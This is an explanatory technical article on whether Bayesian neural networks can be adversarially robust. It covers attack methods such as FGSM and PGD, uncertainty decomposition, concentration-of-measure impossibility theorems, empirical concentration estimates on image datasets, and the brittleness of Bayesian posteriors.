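# Bayesian uncertainty and adversarial robustness: impossibility results, exceptions and evidence

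## Adversarial examples, posteriors and what a guarantee would mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In image recognition, the change can be too small for a person to notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels a photograph "panda" but assigns a different label to a copy that looks identical to the human eye. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the perturbation that most increased a network's error and found that a hardly perceptible one was enough to cause a misclassification.

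A Bayesian neural network (BNN) keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. It averages the predictions of many networks, and their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. Some researchers have argued that this protects a BNN from adversarial examples, but *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) disputes this with experiments. Whether anyone could prove such protection is a separate question that depends on what the proof is supposed to establish.

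### What the attacker may do

A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) expresses the first two as a set of allowed perturbations around each input, then considers the largest loss that any of them can produce. The loss is the quantity that training minimises, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true label. If that loss stays below ln 2, about 0.69, for every allowed perturbation, the true label always has more than half the probability, so no allowed attack can cause a misclassification.

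The most common limit caps the change to any single pixel at some ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify it by arguing that a classifier should not respond to differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, because a camera storing 8 bits per pixel discards them. The limits used in practice are larger. Feng and colleagues give the customary values, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, as 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.1 for FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

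Another common limit is on the Euclidean distance between the original and the changed input. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) uses this limit. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.3 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. A Euclidean limit of 8.4 would also let an attacker turn about 70 pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged, which a limit of 0.3 per pixel forbids.

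Tiny changes per pixel can have a large effect because they add up. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m. Shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs although no single input has moved by more than ε. The same reasoning gives their attack on neural networks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

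x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The gradient ∇ₓ gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss, and FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction in a single step. Its inventors designed it to be fast. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM does not search for the best adversarial example and that repeated smaller steps do better. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes such steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and brings the input back within the ε limit whenever a step leaves it.

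Both methods need the gradient, so they usually assume a white-box attacker, one who knows the model completely. For a BNN, Feng and colleagues define this to include the ability to sample networks from the distribution over weights.

The standard score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. This score is too high if the attack misses an existing adversarial example. Mądry and colleagues tested how often PGD might miss. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that PGD finds losses about as high as any gradient-following method would. They acknowledge that an isolated point with a much higher loss could still exist, and a guarantee has to cover that point too.

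### From one network to a posterior

Suppose that only two networks are possible, A and B, and that before seeing any data we hold them equally likely. This is the prior. A then gives the labels in the training data a probability of 0.6, and B gives them 0.2. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by how well the network accounts for the data, and rescales the results to sum to one:

- A: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, which becomes 0.75
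- B: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, which becomes 0.25

These new probabilities are the posterior. Suppose A gives a new image a 0.9 probability of "cat" and B gives it 0.1. The posterior predictive averages the two, weighted by their posterior probabilities: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. A point estimate keeps a single setting of the parameters, here the more probable network A, and so gives 0.9. Ordinary training is close to this. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, note that minimising the usual loss with a penalty on large weights finds a peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior.

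A real network has a continuum of possible weights, so the average becomes an integral that nobody can compute exactly. In practice, people sample networks, called draws, from the posterior and average their predicted probabilities with equal weight. In the example, about three quarters of many draws would be A.

Sampling from the posterior is hard, and some methods approximate it more closely than others. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) produces draws that approach the exact posterior the longer it runs, but Feng and colleagues consider it practical only up to a few hundred thousand parameters. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and samples from that. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that requires less computation, switches off a random subset of a trained network's units at each prediction and treats the resulting networks as draws.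 A deep ensemble trains several networks, commonly five, from different random starting points and averages their predictions. Ensembles have no formal justification as a way to sample the posterior, but Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, report that they have consistently outperformed the approximate Bayesian methods in benchmarks of uncertainty. They attribute this to the usual variational approximations settling around one peak of a posterior that has many, and so understating how much plausible networks differ. A theorem about the exact posterior therefore does not directly apply to a model that uses dropout.

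### Measuring disagreement

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. With two classes it runs from 0 bits, when one class has all the probability, to 1 bit at 50/50. The total uncertainty of a BNN is the entropy of its posterior predictive, and it splits into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the draws + epistemic uncertainty

The average entropy of the draws' predictions reflects label noise, as the networks estimate it. The remainder is epistemic uncertainty, which is the mutual information between the label and the parameters. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as the reduction in label uncertainty that would come from knowing the parameters. It is zero when all draws make the same prediction. This form of the split goes back to *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*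 (2017), among others.

The table works it out for two equally weighted draws. The true label is "cat", and uncertainties are in bits.

| Situation | P(cat), draw 1 | P(cat), draw 2 | Average | Total | Average entropy of draws | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both draws at 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Confident disagreement | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
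| Mild disagreement | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Both confidently wrong | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Total uncertainty is the same whether two posterior draws both give two labels even odds or each confidently predicts a different label. Epistemic uncertainty distinguishes these cases, so Smith and Gal prefer it for detecting attacks. A smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7 should get an uncertain prediction, but it is not an attack. However, draws that favour different labels without much confidence have an epistemic uncertainty of only 0.12 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg recount this criticism and add that the division into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either depending on the class of models considered.

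The last row matters most for security. Entropy is never negative, so epistemic uncertainty can never exceed total uncertainty. Smith and Gal pointed out that once an attack has made the average prediction confidently wrong, epistemic uncertainty must therefore be low as well. If the average gives "cat" only 0.01, epistemic uncertainty cannot exceed about 0.08 bits, whatever the individual draws predict. No threshold on disagreement will catch that error. The model is protected only if no allowed change to the input brings enough draws to the same wrong answer.

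### Two gradients for the attacker

An attack on a single network has one loss gradient to follow, but an attack on an average of n draws could follow either of two. Several disputes about BNN robustness depend on which one the experimenters used. Let pᵢ be the probability that draw i gives to the true label, and let ∇ℓᵢ be the gradient of that draw's own loss, −log pᵢ.

- Gradient of the loss of the average prediction: Σ pᵢ∇ℓᵢ / Σ pᵢ
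- Average of the draws' gradients: (1/n) Σ ∇ℓᵢ

The first weights each draw by the probability it still gives to the true label, so it concentrates on draws the attack has not yet fooled. The second weights all draws equally, including those it has already fooled.

The gradient of the averaged prediction's loss and the average of the individual draws' loss gradients can point in opposite directions. Suppose two draws give the true label probabilities of 0.90 and 0.20, which average 0.55, and brightening one pixel slightly lowers the first by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.01. The average falls to 0.54, so an attacker following the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss would correctly brighten the pixel. But the first draw's loss rises by about 0.03/0.90 = 0.033 while the second's falls by about 0.01/0.20 = 0.05, so the draws' average loss falls. An attacker following the average of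 the gradients would therefore darken the pixel and make the averaged prediction more accurate.

Feng and colleagues therefore advise attacking the loss of the average, and they regard the gradient of the average loss as the weaker attack for the usual convex losses. The average loss remains a popular target partly because its gradient is easy to estimate. *Adv-BNN* (2018), which proposes a defence combining BNNs with training on adversarial examples, attacks its own model by using one fresh draw per step to increase the average loss. *Comment on "Adv-BNN"* (2019) objects that the gradient of a single draw can be unrepresentative, which makes the average loss harder to increase. Arce and colleagues show that the gradient of the loss of the average is a ratio of two averages, so plugging in a finite sample of draws gives a biased estimate, and they construct a corrected estimator. The bias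 has not been a serious obstacle in practice, since Feng and colleagues used ten draws per step and found no need for more.

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) defines its attacks by the average of the gradients across posterior draws. If this average is proved to vanish, attacks that follow it fail, but adversarial examples that another method would find may still exist.

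### Three things a guarantee could mean

The most direct guarantee is that **the averaged prediction stays correct**, meaning that for a given input, the posterior predictive ranks the true label first at every allowed point. A user who only acts on the model's answer would want this guarantee.

A weaker guarantee is that **the model abstains whenever it would be wrong**. Under the usual rule, described by Feng and colleagues, the model abstains, or declines to classify, when total uncertainty exceeds a threshold. With two classes, this amounts to a confidence threshold. At 0.47 bits, the model answers only if some label has an average probability of about 0.9 or more, and the guarantee means that no allowed change can push the wrong label that high. In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) count only confident errors as adversarial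 examples. They also note that a model that rejects everything except its own training points meets the guarantee but is useless, so the guarantee is meaningful only alongside a requirement that the model answer on ordinary inputs. It doesn't cover attacks meant only to stop the model from answering.

The guarantee might instead be that **most draws from the posterior stay correct**, meaning that networks with, say, 95% of the posterior probability classify every allowed point correctly. This suits a system that samples one network and uses it, but it doesn't ensure that the average prediction is correct. For example, if there are two classes and three draws give the true label probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.01, two of the draws are right but the average, 0.37, is wrong. The reverse can also happen: with 0.99, 0.45 and 0.45, two of the draws are wrong but the average, 0.63, is right.

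The average of the draws can also be robust when none of the draws is, and this gives Bayesian averaging its best chance. Suppose there are ten equally weighted draws, and each can be fooled by some allowed change, but no change fools more than one of them. The attacker must submit a single input, so at least nine draws classify it correctly. If those nine are reasonably confident, the average classifies it correctly too.

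### The intuition under test

BNNs may help against adversarial examples because networks sampled from the posterior should disagree on unusual inputs. Gal and Smith illustrate this in a small example by sampling several functions from a BNN's posterior. The functions all pass through the training data, because the posterior favours networks that fit it, but they take rather arbitrary values away from the data, where nothing constrains them. Smith and Gal also hypothesise that adversarial images lie off the data manifold, the lower-dimensional surface on which natural images are assumed to lie. If so, an attack would move the input to a region where the sampled networks disagree, and uncertainty would rise.

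Some models do have low confidence when they misclassify adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored centre, on FGSM examples made from MNIST with ε = 0.25. It misclassified 55.4% of them, but its average confidence on the mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. A conventional network in the same setting misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. However, radial basis function units generalise poorly.

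Other early results point the opposite way. Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one network can also fool another trained on a different subset of the data. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when their conventional network and a simple linear classifier both misread an adversarial image, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. This evidence is indirect, because the models were separately trained point estimates rather than draws from a posterior. But if draws share their mistakes to a similar degree, an attacker can shift their predictions together, and the measured disagreement will stay low on the adversarial inputs it is supposed to flag.

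## Limits on robustness that hold for every classifier

In 2018, several groups proved that for certain kinds of data, any classifier that makes a few mistakes on ordinary inputs must also have adversarial examples close to most of the inputs it gets right. The proofs rely on concentration of measure and use nothing specific to neural networks. Concentration of measure means that in many high-dimensional distributions, almost every point lies near any set whose probability is not too small. If a classifier's mistakes form such a set, almost every input lies near a mistake.

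### The Gaussian case, step by step

Suppose an input has n coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let E be the set of inputs that some classifier gets wrong, and suppose E has probability 1%. We want to know how far a typical input lies from E.

1. An attacker who may move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε can succeed from every point within ε of E. The probability of this larger set is the share of inputs open to attack.
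2. The shape of E is unknown, so the argument uses the shape that suits the defender best. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which is the main tool of Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, supplies it. Among all sets of equal probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when it expands by ε.
3. The distribution is the same in every direction, so the half-space can be the set where the first coordinate is at most a. Its probability is Φ(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Setting Φ(a) = 0.01 gives a = −2.33.
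4. Expanding the half-space by ε moves its boundary to a + ε. So for an error set of any shape, the share of inputs open to attack is at least Φ(−2.33 + ε).
5. At ε = 2.33 this is Φ(0), or 50%. At ε = 4.65 it is Φ(2.33), or 99%.

These distances do not depend on the number of coordinates n, but the length of an input is about √n. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, that length is about 28, and two random inputs lie about 40 apart. For half of all inputs, the distance to an error is therefore at most 8% of the input's length, and for 99% it is at most 17%. In one dimension, a distance of 2.33 would exceed the length of nearly every input, so intuition from low dimensions is misleading here.

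The result is much weaker when the attacker faces a limit on each coordinate instead of on the total distance. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extended the inequality to such limits. For this Gaussian, the defender's best error set then depends on a single coordinate. The attacker can reach that set from half of all inputs only if the limit on each coordinate is at least 2.33 standard deviations, which is large enough for the change to be perceptible.

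### Four theorems and their premises

Real images are not independent Gaussian noise, so it matters how far the argument extends beyond that case. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial task in which the classifier must tell whether a point in n dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. It proves that if a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. With 500 dimensions and 1% error, this is about 0.10.

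They then trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points only along their own sphere, so that the correct answer never changed, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. By the formula above, the average distance could be at most about 0.23 for an error rate of one in 10 million, so the network was not far from the best possible for its accuracy. Across 60 further networks of three designs, the measured distances also came close to the theoretical limit.

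These errors lie on the data manifold, so Smith and Gal's hypothesis that adversarial inputs lie off it fails for this dataset. A detector that flags only unnatural inputs would miss these errors.

Fawzi and colleagues assume instead that a generator turns d Gaussian numbers into an image, and that moving those numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t. If the classifier assigns no label to more than half of the images, then the share of images whose label some change of size η can alter is at least

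1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

At η = 2L this is 83%. The proof applies the Gaussian argument to the generator's input, then uses the smoothness assumption to bound the resulting change in the image. The changed image is still an output of the generator, so this attack stays on the manifold too. If images average about √d in length, the change is small whenever L is far below √d.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, place a condition on each class. Pixels run from 0 to 1, so images fill a cube, and the probability density of a class must not exceed some bound U (a uniform distribution over the cube has U = 1). Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. A random image from this class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

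1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

For a uniform class and ε = 1, the probability is 99.97%. The proof again starts from a set that fills at least half of the space, here the region with other labels. Expanding that region by ε leaves very little volume outside it, and because the class has bounded density, little of its probability can lie in that volume.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) gives the most general version, which needs only a concentration function α(b). This function is the largest probability that can remain outside a set after expanding it by b, if the original set has at least half of the probability. If a classifier's error rate exceeds α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. To prove this by contradiction, suppose at least half of all inputs lie farther than b from every error. Expanding this set of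 inputs by b leaves out at most α(b), which is less than the probability of the errors, so the expanded set must contain an error. Some input in the original set therefore lies within b of an error, which contradicts the assumption.

Once more than half of the inputs are within reach, a second expansion by b₂ reaches all but a fraction α(b₂) of them. In the Gaussian case α(2.33) = 0.01, so two expansions of 2.33 recover the 4.65 calculated above. Mahloujifar and colleagues list many other distributions with this property, including any distribution with independent coordinates, where the attacker needs to alter only on the order of √n of the n coordinates.

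The theorems differ in what they count as a successful attack, and this matters for the exits below.

| Theorem | Premise about the inputs | Premise about the classifier | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere | Some errors on that sphere | An input the model gets wrong |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Output of a smooth generator with Gaussian input | No label covers more than half of the images | A changed prediction |
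| Shafahi and colleagues | Each class has bounded density on a sphere or cube | The class's label covers at most half of the space | A label other than the original input's class |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | Error rate above α(b) | An input the model gets wrong |

### Why a posterior gives no exemption

A BNN keeps many networks, but it still gives one answer to each input, the class with the highest average probability:

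ŷ(x) = the label y that maximises ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw

The prior and the training data determine the posterior, and integrating over the posterior removes the weights w. The resulting Bayesian classifier is a function from inputs to labels, with its own error set. All four theorems apply to it, because none of them depends on how the classifier computes its labels. They also apply when a stored sample of posterior draws replaces the integral.

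Each draw is itself a classifier, so the limit applies to it too. If the inputs are standard Gaussian and every draw errs on 1% of them, then for each draw at least half of the inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error. If the draws err in different places, their average may err less often than any of them, but this would relax the limit only slowly. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the upper bound on the distance at which half of all inputs become vulnerable from 2.33 to 3.09.

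Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two classifiers can share adversarial perturbations. If the two disagree on at most a share δ of the images, the guarantee above falls by only 2δ when the same perturbation must change both predictions. With 1% disagreement and a change of 2L, the guarantee still covers 81% of images. This holds for two accurate draws even if their weights differ. The theorem covers only pairs, however, so a perturbation that changes two draws' predictions may not change a third's.

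A system might instead sample fresh networks for every query, making its answer random. This does not avoid the problem either. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that their theorem applies to any undesirable set of inputs, not only to errors, so it covers the set on which a freshly sampled network errs at least 10% of the time. If that set has probability 1% and the inputs are Gaussian, half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of it. An attacker who moves an input into the set will succeed at least 10% of the time, without knowing which network the system will sample.

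### Zero error and vanishing error

The theorems of Gilmer et al. and Mahloujifar et al. do not limit the robustness of a classifier that makes no errors, because it has no error set to expand. Gal and Smith's proof about idealised Bayesian networks relies on this exception.

The two spheres can be classified robustly. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, point out that a classifier need only measure the length of the input, and small changes cannot turn a length of 1 into 1.3. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another robust method, based on distances between points. Two random points on the inner sphere lie about √2 apart, and two on the outer sphere lie about 1.3 × √2 apart. Linking all pairs closer than a threshold slightly above √2 therefore joins the inner points into one large cluster and leaves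 the outer points isolated. A small change to a test point does not alter this grouping.

Ordinary training can also find a perfect solution, but not reliably. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, so they could use 500 coefficients to check exactly whether it was correct. With unlimited training data, the network reached zero error and had no adversarial examples. With one million training points, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, yet more than half of its coefficients were outside the correct range. When the researchers started the network at a perfect solution and continued training, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, because training lowered the average loss while the worst-case loss rose.

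A tiny but nonzero error rate improves robustness much less than one might expect. The table applies the Gaussian formula to smaller error sets, for inputs of length 28.

| Error rate | Half of inputs lie within | As a share of input length | 99% of inputs lie within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 8% | 4.65 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 13% | 6.05 |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.75 | 17% | 7.08 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 6.00 | 21% | 8.32 |

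Cutting the classifier's error rate by a factor of ten million raises the first distance by a factor of only 2.6. For that distance to equal the length of the input, the error rate would have to be about 10⁻¹⁷². No test set could confirm such a rate, so high test accuracy cannot show that a model is outside the theorem's range, whether the model is a single network or a posterior predictive.

The other two theorems apply even to a classifier with zero error. Suppose that points are uniformly distributed on a sphere in 784 dimensions and their true class is the hemisphere they lie in. A perfect classifier exists, but by the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, at least 97% of points are within 0.1 of the equator, and an attacker can push them across it. The classifier then gives a new label, which is correct for the new point. Whether this counts as an attack depends on the definition. In image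 recognition, people usually assume that a small change does not alter the true class. Data that satisfy this assumption must have a gap between classes, which this example lacks.

### When the data are not concentrated

The bound for the cube depends heavily on U, and real image classes are far from uniform. Suppose every image in a class keeps each of its 784 pixels within one half of the brightness range and is otherwise uniform. This mild restriction raises U to 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. The guarantee is then empty for any Euclidean limit below about 9.3, and changing every pixel by the customary 0.3 gives a distance of only 8.4. If images lie exactly on a lower-dimensional manifold, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to every pixel to give the manifold some volume. The theorem then applies in principle, although U may still be very large.

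They also tested whether high dimension itself makes classifiers easy to fool. Enlarging each MNIST pixel into a block of b × b identical pixels multiplies the dimension by b². They proved that the change needed to fool every possible classifier then grows by a factor of b, as does the length of the image vector, so the enlargement only rescales the problem. They then compared MNIST enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions and also ten classes. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to attack, with or without training on adversarial examples. They attribute this to weaker correlation between neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10, which makes its classes more spread out.

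The assumption of a smooth generator is open to a similar objection. Bubeck and colleagues observe that people classify images robustly and with few errors, which suggests that any generator able to produce real images must have a very large L. Fawzi and colleagues similarly conclude that if human vision is robust, no smooth generator with a high-dimensional input can describe natural images.

Abstention partly avoids these limits. A model that labels only a small part of the space can keep its confident errors rare, but Shafahi and colleagues note that an attacker could still push inputs into the region where the model abstains.

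### Measurements on image datasets

Several groups have tried to measure how concentrated real images are. They search for a set of images that has, say, 5% of the probability and gains as little probability as possible when expanded to include nearby images. If the set they find gains little, a classifier that erred only on that set would be fairly robust, so concentration alone does not force all classifiers with that error rate to be less robust than that.

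Gilmer and colleagues made a first attempt to measure concentration on MNIST, using a half-space aligned to the direction in which the images vary most. The half-space contained 1% of the images and was an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. Concentration therefore cannot account for most of that network's weakness.

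Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimate concentration from samples by searching a restricted family of shapes for the slowest-growing set. They proved that the growth of the best set in the family converges to the true concentration if the number of samples and the complexity of the shapes increase together at suitable rates. Their search is heuristic, however, and may miss the best set. For per-pixel limits, they cover dense clusters of images with boxes and use everything outside the boxes as the error set. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, they found a set that grew from 5.9% of images to 18.1%. They also compared the network Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples with a set closer to it in clean error. The network's error rose from 12.7% to 53% under attack, while the set grew from 14.2% to only 29%.

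Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with half-spaces and found sets that grow even less. They first checked the method on artificial Gaussian data, where it gave 84.18% and the correct answer was 84.13%. The table gives some of their results for images.

| Dataset | Per-pixel limit | Initial error set | Set found with boxes, after expansion | Initial half-space | Half-space, after expansion |
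|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% | 7.24% | 1.25% | 1.75% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | 5.92% | 11.56% | 5.33% | 6.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% | 18.13% | 5.22% | 6.28% |

Concentration therefore permits a classifier with about 5% error on CIFAR-10 to have a robust accuracy of almost 94%. This is strong evidence that the theorems do not explain the adversarial examples found on these datasets, and it means that they do not rule out a robust BNN there. But the measurements show only that a suitable error set exists. Nobody has shown that a learning algorithm could produce the corresponding classifier, which would be correct everywhere except in one half-space.

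In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) argue that the classifier whose error set grows least would be an odd one to learn. For two Gaussian clusters, one per class, that error set is a half-space on the far side of one cluster, well away from the other class, where any sensible method would get the label right. Real errors tend to occur near the boundary between classes, where an error set grows faster.

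They therefore restricted the search to images whose labels are doubtful. They scored the label uncertainty of each CIFAR-10 test image using labels from many human annotators. The score is one minus the share of annotators who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. It is 0 if everyone chose the official label and 2 if everyone chose the same other label. The average was below 0.1 for all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for the images that leading robust models misclassified.

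For a model with 8% clean error and a limit of 8/255, requiring the error set to average at least 0.17 lowered the estimated ceiling on robust accuracy from about 90% to about 82%. The best model in the comparison reached 66%. The 82% is less firm than a theorem because the value of 0.17 describes the errors of existing models, and a different kind of model might err elsewhere. The search also used unions of boxes, and a better choice of shapes might raise the estimate, as half-spaces had done for the earlier measurements.

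### Data for which robust classifiers exist

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) ask what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. They scale the inputs to lie within a ball of radius 1. If some classifier has a robust error of at most δ against Euclidean changes of size ε, then at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its probability inside a region whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε), where n is the number of input dimensions. For n = 784 and ε = 0.1, e^(−nε) is about 10⁻³⁴.

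This is because robustly classified points must lie at least ε inside the region with their label, and shrinking a high-dimensional region removes nearly all of its volume. When the radius of a 784-dimensional ball shrinks from 1 to 0.9, only about 10⁻³⁶ of its volume remains. Pal and colleagues call data confined to such a tiny volume "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure makes robustness impossible in the theorems above, while "concentrated" data are data to which those theorems do not apply.

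A small volume is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if each class has its own small region and the regions overlap little even after expanding by 2ε. In one of their examples, the first class lies around a fixed point on a sphere, at distances spread uniformly between 0 and 0.1, so its density grows without limit towards that point. The second class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. An attacker who can move an input by at most 0.01 can reach the boundary from only a tenth of the first class and, in high dimensions, from almost none of the second. A flat boundary is therefore robust for about 95% of inputs. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee adversarial examples for the first class, because the density of that class has no upper bound.

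Pal and colleagues infer from human vision that natural images probably have such a structure. The argument is plausible, but it does not show whether training finds the robust classifier that this structure makes possible.

### Robust classifiers that are too hard to find

Bubeck and colleagues distinguish four possible reasons known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. The concentration theorems concern only whether a robust classifier exists.

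Their results make a shortage of data a less likely reason. If a finite list of candidate classifiers contains a robust one, a learner can choose the candidate with the fewest errors under attack on the training set. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. But the list may be exponentially long, and checking every candidate would then take exponential time.

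Bubeck and colleagues also constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists but is hard to find. The inputs look like Gaussian noise except within a hidden subspace, where the two classes are far apart but share many statistical moments with the Gaussian. Anyone who knows the subspace can classify robustly. Someone who doesn't know it can still classify accurately with a simple linear rule, but small changes to the input make that rule fail. They proved that finding a robust classifier takes an exponential number of steps for any algorithm that uses the data only through approximate averages, even if those averages are extremely precise. Most standard learning algorithms work this way, including stochastic gradient descent.

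Variational inference for a BNN usually also relies on stochastic gradient descent, so fitting a distribution over weights would not remove this obstacle. The theorem does not apply to the exact posterior, because it can depend on every detail of the data, but computing it might take exponential time. On such a task, a proof that the exact posterior predictive is robust could be correct even if no BNN that people can train is robust. The task is artificial, and the theorem does not show that robust features are hidden in this way in natural images.

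## How small errors in the prior or the data can move a posterior

A posterior depends on the prior, the model and the training data, so an error in any of them can change a prediction even if nobody alters the test input. Even a tiny error can do this, because Bayes' rule multiplies prior weights by likelihoods, which can differ by many orders of magnitude.

### How a prior weight of 0.001 becomes 91%

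Suppose a prior gives one component a weight of 0.001 and everything else 0.999. The component gives the observed data a likelihood of 0.01, and the rest gives them 0.000001. Bayes' rule then yields:

- Component: 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, which becomes 0.91
- Everything else: 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000001, which becomes 0.09

If an analyst left this component out of the prior, its posterior probability would be zero. The probability of any event differs by at most 0.001 between the two priors, but by as much as 0.91 between the two posteriors.

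This sensitivity can help or harm, depending on the component. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) considers a prior that excludes the distribution the data come from. The posterior then stays wrong however much data accumulate, unless the prior also includes a component around that distribution, in which case any weight above zero is enough for the posterior to converge to the truth. The same sensitivity lets a mistaken or planted component dominate the posterior.

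### What the brittleness theorems prove

Owhadi and colleagues studied how far a posterior conclusion can move when the model changes slightly, using several definitions of "slightly". The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Under the Prokhorov distance, two distributions are also close if one is the other shifted by a small amount. Two models can also be defined as close if they agree on a finite number of moments, such as the mean and the mean square.

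Their first theorem, which covers total variation and Prokhorov distance, lets each distribution in a Bayesian model move by some fixed distance, however small. If the measurements are fine enough, then for any data set of any size, some permitted version of the model pushes the posterior estimate of a quantity, such as the mean of the unknown distribution, to the top of the range the prior allowed, and another pushes it to the bottom. The main condition is that no distribution in the model puts noticeable probability on a very small region, which holds for most continuous models.

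One of their examples has a single observation, 0.5, from an unknown distribution between 0 and 1. Model A has a parameter θ, uniform between 0 and 1. The distribution has most of its probability near 1 when θ is near 1, and near 0 when θ is near 0. By symmetry, the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. Model B is the same, except that for every θ below 0.999, the density in a narrow interval around 0.5 is a billion times smaller. If the interval is 0.001 wide, no event's probability changes by more than 0.001. But the observation is now almost impossible unless θ is at least 0.999, so about 99.9% of the posterior probability moves to those values and the estimate of the mean rises to nearly 1. Reducing the density for all but the lowest values of θ would instead move the estimate to nearly 0.

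The measurement has to be fine because a small change to a distribution can remove only a small amount of probability. Under model A with θ = 0.5, a reading rounded to the nearest 0.1 is 0.5 about 7.5% of the time, and a change of 0.001 can remove little more than 1% of that probability. If the reading is exact to six decimal places, its probability is below one in a million, and the same change can remove all of it.

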